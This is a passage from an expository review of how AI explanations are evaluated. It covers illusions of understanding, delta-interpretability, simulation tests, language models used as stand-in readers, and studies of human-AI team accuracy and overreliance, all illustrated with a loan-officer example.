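Asking people to explain a model back, which seems the obvious remedy, had mixed results in the lending study. After writing their explanations, 48% of the moderated group lowered their ratings, compared with 25% of the crowd workers, whose average rating didn't change significantly. Chromik and colleagues think that explaining helps only people willing to put in the effort. The moderated group did spend longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7, but they were also younger and had a researcher watching them, so effort may not be the only reason for the difference.

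Taking the test didn't lower people's ratings either, and the moderated group's average went up a little. Both groups' averages fell when people saw how many questions they had got wrong. A lender that wanted its loan officers to find out how well they understood its model would therefore have to show them the right answers, not just ask them to make predictions.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends something similar for scientists. He argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that tools such as preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses before collecting data, can expose false understanding. A loan officer could do the same by writing down the risk she expects for each applicant before looking at the model's output. If she expected 35% for Ben and the model predicted 10%, she would know she had missed something.

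People who rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something haven't necessarily found a specific gap in their knowledge. In three experiments with 831 people in total, Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing also made people less sure of unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, which showed that the drop wasn't just due to rating things twice. Asking people for explanations could be a gentle way to make them less overconfident, but it could also make a loan officer doubt something she understood correctly because she failed to explain something else.

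People can rate their understanding lower without understanding more than before. Chromik and colleagues tested each participant only once, so they couldn't measure whether the examination taught them anything. Most participants thought it had helped them judge their own understanding, and one said that repeating it would improve their understanding of the model.

Xuan and colleagues suggest stating what an explanation leaves out, though they didn't test whether this works. Beside Ana's sum, the lender could write that removing the missed payment might change her risk by more than 12 points or by less. If she read it, this note would address one of the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed, because it would tell her something about what a fuller explanation would contain.

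### Is the feeling worth anything as evidence?

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is too unreliable to count as evidence, because people are generally overconfident. Ylikoski replies that critics have questioned the research on general overconfidence, and that Keil's experiments support a narrower conclusion. For Ylikoski, understanding is the ability to predict what something will do, control it, or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The feeling of understanding is a fallible but useful sign of that ability. It gives people the confidence to try things and helps them judge when they know enough to stop looking.

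People do have to stop looking for explanations at some point. Keil points out that most researchers who use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how a computer turns the signals into an image. They rely on colleagues who know more, and their science still works. Ana doesn't need to understand random forests either, as long as she knows when to ask someone who does. But the illusion of understanding can make her stop before she has asked everything she needs to.

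Xuan and colleagues' results suggest when to trust the feeling of understanding. People who correctly judged statements about what an explanation showed were more confident than those who got them wrong, but on statements about what it left out, people who had misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. So if Ana feels sure that her missed payment counted against her, she is probably right. If she feels just as sure that she would have got the loan without it, her confidence is a poor guide, because she can't work that out from the sum she read.

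## Can the audience be written into a definition or a test?

People are poor judges of what an explanation has taught them, so a lender that wants to know whether its explanations work has to test someone. In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) define interpretability by such a test. They argue that a way of explaining a model is interpretable only to a particular recipient, and only if that recipient does better at some task afterwards.

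### A ratio of errors

Under their definition, a procedure is δ-interpretable (δ is the Greek letter delta) for a recipient if

error after ≤ δ × error before

Both errors are averages on a stated task over a stated distribution, the population of cases the test draws on. A δ of 1 means the information made no difference, and a lower δ is better.

Suppose Ana's lender tests how well two loan officers can tell which applicants went on to default. It then shows them its explanations for a set of past applicants, gives them a similar test on other applicants, and compares their answers on the two tests.

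| | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New officer | 30% | 24% | 24 / 30 = 0.8 |
| Experienced officer | 10% | 12% | 12 / 10 = 1.2 |

The explanations helped the new officer but made the experienced one perform worse, perhaps because she gave up a sound rule of her own. Whether the explanations are interpretable therefore depends on which officer is using them.

The recipient also has to remain the same kind of model. If it is a program that adds up weighted features, the information can change its weights or which features it uses, but the program cannot use a rule about how two features combine. Without this condition, the lender could "explain" a neural network to a simple formula by replacing the formula with a second neural network.

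The condition is precise for a program but not for a person, because nobody can list all the rules that a loan officer can learn. Even for a program, applying the condition can require judgement. In *TIP*, a revised version of the proposal, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) describe a formula for predicting healthcare costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its designers added 19 variables from a more complex model, which cut its error from 103.64% of average spending to 95.83%, a δ of 0.925. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that the formula had become more complex in the standard mathematical sense, but they still count it as the same kind of model because experts could take in the extra variables.

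### What remains to be chosen

Someone still has to choose the readers. If the lender averaged its two officers' error rates, the average would fall from 20% to 18%, and the resulting δ of 0.9 would not show the harm to the experienced officer. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest reporting the largest δ when a test covers several populations of cases. Applying the same rule to readers would give a δ of 1.2.

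A ratio can also make a small improvement look large. An officer whose error falls from 2% to 1% has a δ of 0.5, while one whose error falls from 30% to 18% has a δ of 0.6, although the second officer's error fell twelve times as far.

The choice of cases matters too, because an explanation may help with ordinary applicants and mislead officers about unusual ones. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore add a second number, γ (gamma), which is the rise in the recipient's error on altered or unusual cases after the explanation, divided by the rise before it. Suppose the new officer was wrong about 40% of unusual applicants before the explanations and 39% afterwards. He has improved on both kinds of applicant, but the gap between his error rates on ordinary and unusual cases has grown from 10 points to 15, so γ is 1.5.

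The choice of what to count as an error has the largest effect. In one example, an engineer at a semiconductor plant read a list of at most four rules that a program had found in his production data. He traced a problem to some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers that met the specification rose from 80% to 81%. The share that failed fell from 20% to 19%, a δ of 0.95. This is a useful result on a real task, but with one engineer and no comparison, it's hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

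Another of their examples counts the words that experts considered important but the explanation didn't select. An explanation can score well on this measure by agreeing with the experts, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. The 2017 paper also allows human satisfaction or confidence as the measure when people don't intend to act on what they learn. Under that measure, an empty explanation could get an excellent δ if it reassured Ana.

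The definition is also harder to apply to people than to state. The 2018 paper lists four results with a human recipient, but only the engineer's was measured both before and after. Two come from a study in which 47 students used rules to judge whether patients had a disease. The students got 97% right with one format and 82% with another, and Dhurandhar and colleagues assumed that they would have got 50% right without any rules. The fourth compares how closely two decision trees matched a black box, so it doesn't include a person's error. All four have a γ of 0, which means that nobody tested unusual cases, though it could be mistaken for a perfect score.

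### Does a lower error show understanding?

Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017) rely on the recipient's performance because an observer can't look inside the recipient. If the two have no shared language, the only sign that information got across is a change in what the recipient does. Without the performance requirement, they warn, "anything that one can elucidate is then an explanation for everything else". The requirement would rule out the astrological answer to Ana, since knowing her birthday wouldn't help her predict any of the lender's decisions.

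But people can also make fewer mistakes without understanding anything. Suppose the lender's model is wrong for 15% of applicants, and the lender gives the new officer the model's recommendations without any reasons. If he copies them, his error rate falls from 30% to 15%. The recommendations alone would then have a δ of 0.5, which is better than the 0.8 he achieved with explanations.

The lender can prevent copying by taking the recommendations away before the test. This matches the definition for a program, which receives information, changes its weights, and then handles new cases alone. The officer might still improve by memorising a tip, such as "refuse anyone who has changed jobs twice this year". The tip might be good advice about borrowers even if the lender's model doesn't use job changes.

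To find out whether a loan officer understands the model, the lender has to ask him what the model would do, not who will default. If the model is too harsh on carers, an officer who learns this will get better at predicting the model, but if he also adopts its standards, he will get worse at judging which carers will default. Asking what the model would do if an applicant's details were changed would be a stricter test, since Ylikoski counts the ability to say what would have happened under other conditions as part of understanding. δ can summarise the results of any of these tests, but it is evidence of understanding only if the task requires understanding.

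Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose involving the audience earlier. The user first states what kind of explanation would count as an answer, and a designer then builds a program that produces that kind or shows that it can't be done. The idea comes from van Fraassen's relation of relevance. A chemist could ask which part of a molecule led to its classification, using an existing chemical query language. An investigator could ask for arguments for and against a conclusion.

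An auditor could check whether an explanation had the requested form without testing anyone. Naik and Turán limit the proposal to fields such as chemistry, medicine and forensics, where users already know roughly what they mean by an explanation. Ana has no such language for loans. Naik and Turán also assume that users can, by definition, understand whatever they ask for, which the experiments on the illusion of understanding give good reason to doubt.

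### Three levels of evaluation

It takes a lot of time and money to test loan officers on real applications, so researchers often test something cheaper. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three levels, which would look like this for Ana's lender:

| Level | Who takes part | What the lender would do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, on the real task or part of it | Have loan officers assess applications with the explanations |
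| Human-grounded | Ordinary people, on a simplified task | Have volunteers predict the model's output for invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Have a program measure a property of the explanations, such as how many features they cite |

At the most demanding level of evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare a program's explanations with ones that people have written. If an officer spots more mistakes with a colleague's notes than with SHAP charts, the charts still need improvement, even if they help more than having no explanation.

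Simplified tasks include choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output (forward simulation), and working out what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). Tests without people are suitable when earlier experiments have validated the property they measure. They may also be the only option when a method is too new to try on people or an experiment would be unethical.

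Each test that is easier to run depends on one that is harder to run. The lender can use a count of features to judge understanding only if some experiment has found that people better understand explanations that cite fewer features. The lender can apply that experiment's result to loan officers only if the people who do well at its simplified task would also do well at the job. If nobody checks these links, a researcher could spend years improving a score that has nothing to do with how well officers understand the model.

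Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each cell records how well the method served the task. Statistical methods could then look for hidden factors that make some tasks alike, such as how much time the user has, or whether she needs to understand one decision or the whole model. A nurse at a bedside and a moderator of social media posts might need similar explanations, because both have to judge a single case quickly. The table would help researchers choose a simpler test that suits a given job, but filling each cell requires an experiment on the real task, which takes more work.

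### Where cheaper tests went wrong

Sparsity is an attractive measure because a program can count the features an explanation uses, but it is a doubtful measure of understanding. The lender's model used only two features, yet Ana's SHAP explanation still suggested a false rule. Counting also fails when explanations use different units. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases).

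Simulation tests involve real people, but people can pass them without learning anything from an explanation. For example, LIME fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one case, and its explanation includes an estimate of the model's output. Someone who sees the explanation for a test case can give that estimate as their answer. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by guessing the correct answer instead of predicting what the model will do.

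Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests that block both shortcuts. They never explained the cases for which people had to predict the model's output, and they balanced those cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In a counterfactual version, the students predicted the model's output for an edited case before and after they saw an explanation of the original. Some of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

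The five methods produced only two statistically significant improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and prototype-based explanations raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons in their main analysis, so about one would probably reach significance by chance even if no explanation worked. The students had also seen the examples twice by the time they made their second predictions, so practice may account for some of the gains.

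The results also suggest a problem with using sparsity as a test. LIME's explanations used five features for both kinds of data, so a count of features could not distinguish them. Yet the explanations raised accuracy by 11 points on incomes and only 1 point on film reviews. Each figure could be off by about 9 points, so the real difference may be much smaller.

Asking people which explanations are good didn't work well either. The students' ratings didn't appear to predict how much an explanation helped them in the counterfactual test. They rated a combination of all the methods among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

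Even a careful simulation test may poorly predict what people do when they make their own decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two situations using 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photos of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

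In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people saw its recommendation and explanation and made their own judgement about the food.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
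| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction task would have learned that people preferred the similar plates and that the type of explanation made no difference to their accuracy. On the decision task, the preference reversed. People liked the ingredient lists better, even though these made them more likely to go along with the AI's mistakes. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to which explanation to use.

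Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict what an AI will decide must study its explanations, so they prefer the ones easier to read. People who are judging food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Eleven other people did the decision task while thinking aloud. Most of them preferred the similar plates, as people had on the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

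The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, online workers who judge photos of food have little at stake, so even the "actual" decision was very different from a doctor's or a loan officer's. Like the decision task, the prediction task showed no difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations. But it didn't detect the difference between them when the AI was wrong, which is when a lender most needs its officers to pay attention.

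Simulation tests leave out some requirements. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Dhurandhar, give the example of uncertainty. An officer who decides when to rely on the model needs to know which of its outputs are uncertain. She could predict every refusal correctly without knowing this. They suggest testing it directly by asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model was uncertain.

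### Programs that stand in for readers

Researchers can test an explanation on a simulated reader instead of recruiting people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a program to answer the question study participants would face, using the same information they would see. If the program can't learn to answer, the explanation probably doesn't contain what a person would need. Success is weaker evidence that the explanation would help people, because a program may find a pattern across thousands of explanations that nobody would notice after reading twenty.

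Bayesian teaching uses a simulated reader to choose the explanation in the first place. A program called the teacher starts with a model of what the reader believes and how she would revise her beliefs after seeing an example. It picks examples with a probability that depends on how strongly each would lead her to the right conclusion:

P(example) = reader's belief in the truth after this example / sum of the same quantity over all the examples

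Suppose a loan officer thinks it equally likely that the model mainly penalises missed payments or short times in a job. The truth is missed payments. She also thinks that the model refuses 90% of people who have whichever feature it penalises, and 10% of everyone else. If the teacher shows her Ana's refusal, her belief in the truth stays at 50%, since Ana has both features. If it shows her the refusal of someone with a missed payment and ten years in the same job, her belief rises to

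(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

With only these two examples available, the teacher picks the second with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. An officer who at first gave the truth only a 20% chance would reach 69% after the same example, so she might need another. The formula includes the audience as the reader's starting beliefs, but the teacher will choose badly if it gets those beliefs wrong. The theory of how people read saliency maps offers one way to model such a reader. The same research group used Bayesian teaching to explain an image classifier in 2021.

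Many researchers now use a language model as the reader. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this method to neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what made a neuron active, then used only that description to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of another text. The description scored higher when the guesses were closer to the neuron's actual activity. The score measures how useful the description is to GPT-4, and an engineer might interpret the same description differently.

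More recent evidence raises the question of whether such readers use explanations much at all. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had four language models predict how text classifiers would label new texts, such as which occupation a short biography described. Each classifier was right about half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%. But even when the readers saw only the names of the possible labels, with no examples or explanations, they scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier:

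0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Explanations then added only a little for three of the four readers, and the pattern reversed for the fourth. In one set of biographies, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the label. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped more when labels were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, so the readers may ignore explanations mainly when they can do the task themselves.

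One possible remedy is to replace the labels with names like "Class 1", so that the reader has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues tried this with an explanation that only revealed the original name of each label. It beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend using an explanation like this as a control, including more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone.

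These readers were small by 2026 standards and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. That wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for people. Hong and Roth's model reader often made different predictions from their human volunteers. People also project their own beliefs onto a model, so a stand-in that does the same can be realistic, but only if its expectations resemble those of the people it replaces. An experienced loan officer's expectations differ from Ana's.

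### When the reader is a machine

A stand-in doesn't have to resemble a person if the intended reader is a program. The definition of δ-interpretability allows for such a reader, and the 2017 paper says the recipient could even have superhuman abilities. Explanations are also much easier to test on a program than on an officer, because the lender can restore the program to its earlier state before trying another explanation, while an officer can't unlearn what she has read.

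Dhurandhar and colleagues tried this with data on home-equity loans, using a complex model to improve a decision tree. The complex model supplied a weight for each past borrower, which was lower when it had less confidence in the recorded outcome, so the tree could concentrate on the clearer cases. The tree's error fell from 28.9% to 28.4%, a δ of 0.98. The weights count as interpretable under the definition because the tree could use them, but a list of thousands of weights would explain nothing to Ana.

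The most accurate model isn't always the best source of information for a machine reader. In another experiment, five neural networks of different sizes each supplied weights to a very simple network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The most accurate network had almost total confidence on nearly 98% of the images, so its weights were nearly all the same and conveyed very little. A smaller and less accurate network, whose confidence varied more, produced a δ of 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the most accurate one. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare this to an exceptional teacher who can't tell which parts of a subject students will find difficult.

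In an experiment on smells, a complex model helped a simple one predict whether people would find a molecule pleasant, cutting the simple model's error from 32% to 26%. The researchers then showed experts the five features that mattered most in the simple model. The experts recognised them as describing the molecule's shape and how charge moves within it, and further studies followed. The ratio of the two errors, δ = 0.81, measures how much the complex model helped the simple one. To measure what the experts gained, the researchers would have to test how well the experts could predict a smell before and after seeing the five features.

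## Do explanations help people make better decisions with a model?

A loan officer who can predict what the lender's model will do may still make bad loans. She reads the model's recommendation, perhaps with a SHAP chart beside it, and then approves or refuses the application herself. The lender has to evaluate the officer and the model together because both affect the decision.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call it complementary performance when a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. They argue that a rational developer would use such a team only if it improved the decisions.

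### The arithmetic of taking advice

Suppose the model recommends approving or refusing each applicant and is right 80% of the time. The officer accepts 95% of its correct recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. There are only two options, so whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, she makes the right decision. Her accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

An officer who accepted every recommendation would score 80%. For every 100 applicants, the first officer corrects 2 of the model's 20 mistakes but adds 4 by rejecting correct recommendations.

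To beat the model, she has to correct more mistakes than she adds:

0.20 × share of wrong advice rejected > 0.80 × share of correct advice rejected

This means she must reject wrong advice more than four times as often as correct advice. She now rejects 10% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice, which is only twice as often. The task also gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right 90% of the time, she would have to reject wrong advice more than nine times as often as correct advice, and at 95%, more than nineteen times.

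Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An officer's accuracy can rise without any improvement in this ability:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
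|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Explanations make her more trusting | 99% | 98% | 79.6% |
| Explanations make her more discerning | 95% | 70% | 82% |

In the second row, the explanations raise her accuracy by 1.6 points, although she now misses almost all of the model's mistakes. A study that reported only her accuracy would count this as a success, but the lender could do slightly better by using the model without her.

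The lender might still want to keep the officer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that a person can be worth including if she prevents rare but very costly errors. If the two mistakes she corrected involved large frauds, they might matter more to the lender than the four good recommendations she rejected.

### Better than a person, worse than the AI

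Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations without complementary performance. Three of the studies they reviewed had these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

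In each study, people did much better with the AI's help than without it, but not as well as the AI would have done alone. The last row is from Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photos of food.

Comparing people who have AI help with people who don't also leaves it unclear whether the explanation helped, since it usually comes with a recommendation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who got no AI help, people who got only the AI's predictions, and people who got predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further.

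Explanations may have had little to add in the earlier studies. If an AI system is far more accurate than the people using it, they will probably make most of its mistakes and many others, so they can rarely correct it. Bansal and colleagues therefore set up a fairer test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

In two of the study's three tasks, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. The AI got 84% of the reviews right, while people working without it in a pilot got 87% right on beers and 85% on books. The third task had 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test, on which the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot scored 67%. Participants earned money for each correct answer and a bonus for high scores. On the reviews, the bonus required a score above 90%, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

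One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage showing how likely it was to be right. The other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted words or sentences in the reviews or gave short arguments for answers to the law questions. Each group had about 100 people.

On all three tasks, the people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than both the AI alone and the people who worked alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and the two together scored 89%. To gain those 5 points over the AI, participants must have rejected at least 5 of every 16 wrong recommendations, and more if they also rejected some correct ones.

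Explanations didn't measurably add to this. People who also saw why the AI had made its recommendation scored 88% on the beer reviews, compared with 89% without explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks either. Participants in the pilot had complained about the quality of the explanations, so the researchers also tried highlighting the reviews by hand, but this didn't significantly improve the results.

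The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommendation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanations made them more likely to accept its advice either way. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and become more suspicious of the AI.

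The experiment shows that an explanation has to be compared with a simpler source of help, though it doesn't show that people learn nothing from explanations. Ana's lender already shows the officer a number for how close each applicant is to its limit. A SHAP chart would have to help her make better decisions than she can with that number alone.

### Would a readable model help?

The explanations in the review tasks came from a second program or from a person, so people might make better decisions if they could see the model itself. If so, that would strengthen Rudin's case for using readable models instead of explaining black boxes.

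In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether interpretable models help people notice mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount.

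Some participants saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. They chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always predicted the same price, so any differences in people's estimates would come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting what it would do, so by the standard of forward simulation they understood it best. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants' own estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.

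The more surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting this error. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw a black box. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices had the same result.

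One possible reason is that people who saw the weights had already worked out the model's high price, which then influenced their own estimate. People with a black box often expected the model to allow for the odd layout, as a person would, which is another case of belief projection. Their guess about the model was wrong, but it may have helped them by giving them a lower, more sensible starting point.

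The other possible reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, 800 people priced apartments without first guessing the model's prediction. Again, those who saw the weights corrected the model less, which suggests that guessing the prediction first wasn't the whole explanation. The gap between the groups essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so many of the people who saw the weights could use that information but apparently hadn't noticed it on their own.

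These results suggest that making a model readable is not enough for its users to catch its mistakes. If Ana's lender replaced its neural network with a short formula, a loan officer could check every step of the calculation and still overlook something strange in an application.

The experiments don't refute Rudin's main argument, though. They compared a readable model with a black box that had no explanation, while she compares readable models with black boxes that come with post-hoc explanations. An officer with a SHAP chart might have been just as distracted as one looking at the weights, and the chart could also have misrepresented the model. Nothing in the results suggests that the lender would do better with a black box and post-hoc explanations.

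The researchers also relied on the model's readability to design apartments that would fool it, since they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this would have been harder with a black box. An engineer at the lender could find a similar flaw in the same way and fix it before any officer used the model. This may matter more for Rudin's argument than how well an officer performs, because fixing the formula corrects the mistake for every future applicant.

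Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention other advantages of a readable model. People can check it for features that it shouldn't use, such as race, and they may be more willing to adopt it. On ordinary apartments, participants who used the readable model were as accurate as the others. But the study tested only one kind of formula, and its participants were lay people, so experienced estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms.

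### Do experts do better?

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, including a few with doctors and other experts. Of these, 47 compared people with and without the maps. On at least one measure, 26 found that the maps helped performance, 14 found that they hurt it and 33 found no effect. These counts overlap because some studies had several results, and they don't show how large the effects were.

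The results make more sense if we separate two kinds of task. In the first, people judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or looking for faults. Maps often helped with this, most consistently with finding biases. They usually helped more when the AI was wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In the second, people judge the image and may use the AI's advice. Maps helped much less often with this, and only when the AI was right.

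The same map could help an engineer discover that a classifier relies on the hospital's name in the corner of a scan, but lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that tested the map only with its engineers could wrongly conclude that the map was ready for its doctors.

Müller describes three studies with medical images, by Sayres and colleagues (2019), Jungmann and colleagues (2023) and Jin and colleagues (2024), in which maps usually didn't help experts classify the images. In the 2019 study, the maps helped experts judge whether a disease was present, but only when the AI was right. They also misled some experts into diagnosing problems in normal images, so expertise didn't protect against overreliance. One possible explanation is that a bright patch made them look for something abnormal where they otherwise wouldn't have.

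Maps didn't improve experts' accuracy in finding mines in sonar images either. But only about 9% of the studies in the review tested experts in the relevant field, so there is less evidence about experts than about lay people. These experts were also looking at images, whereas a loan officer reads numbers and job histories and may not respond to a chart in the same way.

### Explanations that try to persuade

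A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for a prediction, which is easier to read than a chart. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such paragraphs lead to better decisions. Their 320 participants judged either whether people earned more than a certain amount or whether students would pass a class. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their decision was right.

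GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, made a prediction for every case. It was correct for roughly three-quarters of the incomes and two-thirds of the students. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also read GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the model's predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style had a smaller one, perhaps because people didn't believe its exaggerated language. A lender that wants its officers to accept more of the model's advice might therefore do best with explanations that don't seem to be trying to persuade them.

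The researchers then looked separately at the cases GPT-4o got right and those it got wrong. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence. Much of the extra reliance seemed to come from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, and people who saw only the predictions seemed better at telling good advice from bad.

It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate themselves. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make people accept 5 points more of both its correct and its wrong predictions. Their accuracy would rise by

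0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of 2 points. The improvement would disappear if acceptance of wrong predictions rose a little more than twice as much as acceptance of correct ones. The result is therefore compatible with a small gain in accuracy, but not a large one.

About 30% of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o. The share was 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance, and they aren't evidence that persuasive explanations helped people correct the model.

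Two other studies that Marusich and colleagues cite suggest that convincing prose has effects that can't be seen in people's decisions. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025) rewrote SHAP explanations as stories, which helped readers understand the AI's reasoning much better but didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions.

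Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to newer language models and compared their explanations and predictions with GPT-4o's. They didn't expect very different results from the newer models, but the newer explanations might still be more useful, since they weren't tested on people.

### What the studies show when combined

A single experiment may have too few participants to detect a small benefit, so researchers have combined many experiments in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations had no effect on people's performance compared with showing them the AI's predictions alone. Müller notes that people who had both predictions and explanations did outperform people who had no help. The three-group experiment from 2020 found the same pattern.

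The analysis drew its 44 studies from only nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). It found explanations more effective with text than with data in tables, so they may help lenders less, since loan records are tables.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If officers' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, for example, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points. Positive values in the table mean that the person and the AI did better together:

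| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The benefit to people may be somewhat overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies in which the AI had helped. They found no signs of similar bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

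The last two rows show that the outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. When people identified birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, a loan officer will find it harder to improve on her lender's model as it becomes more accurate than she is, even if its explanations stay equally good.

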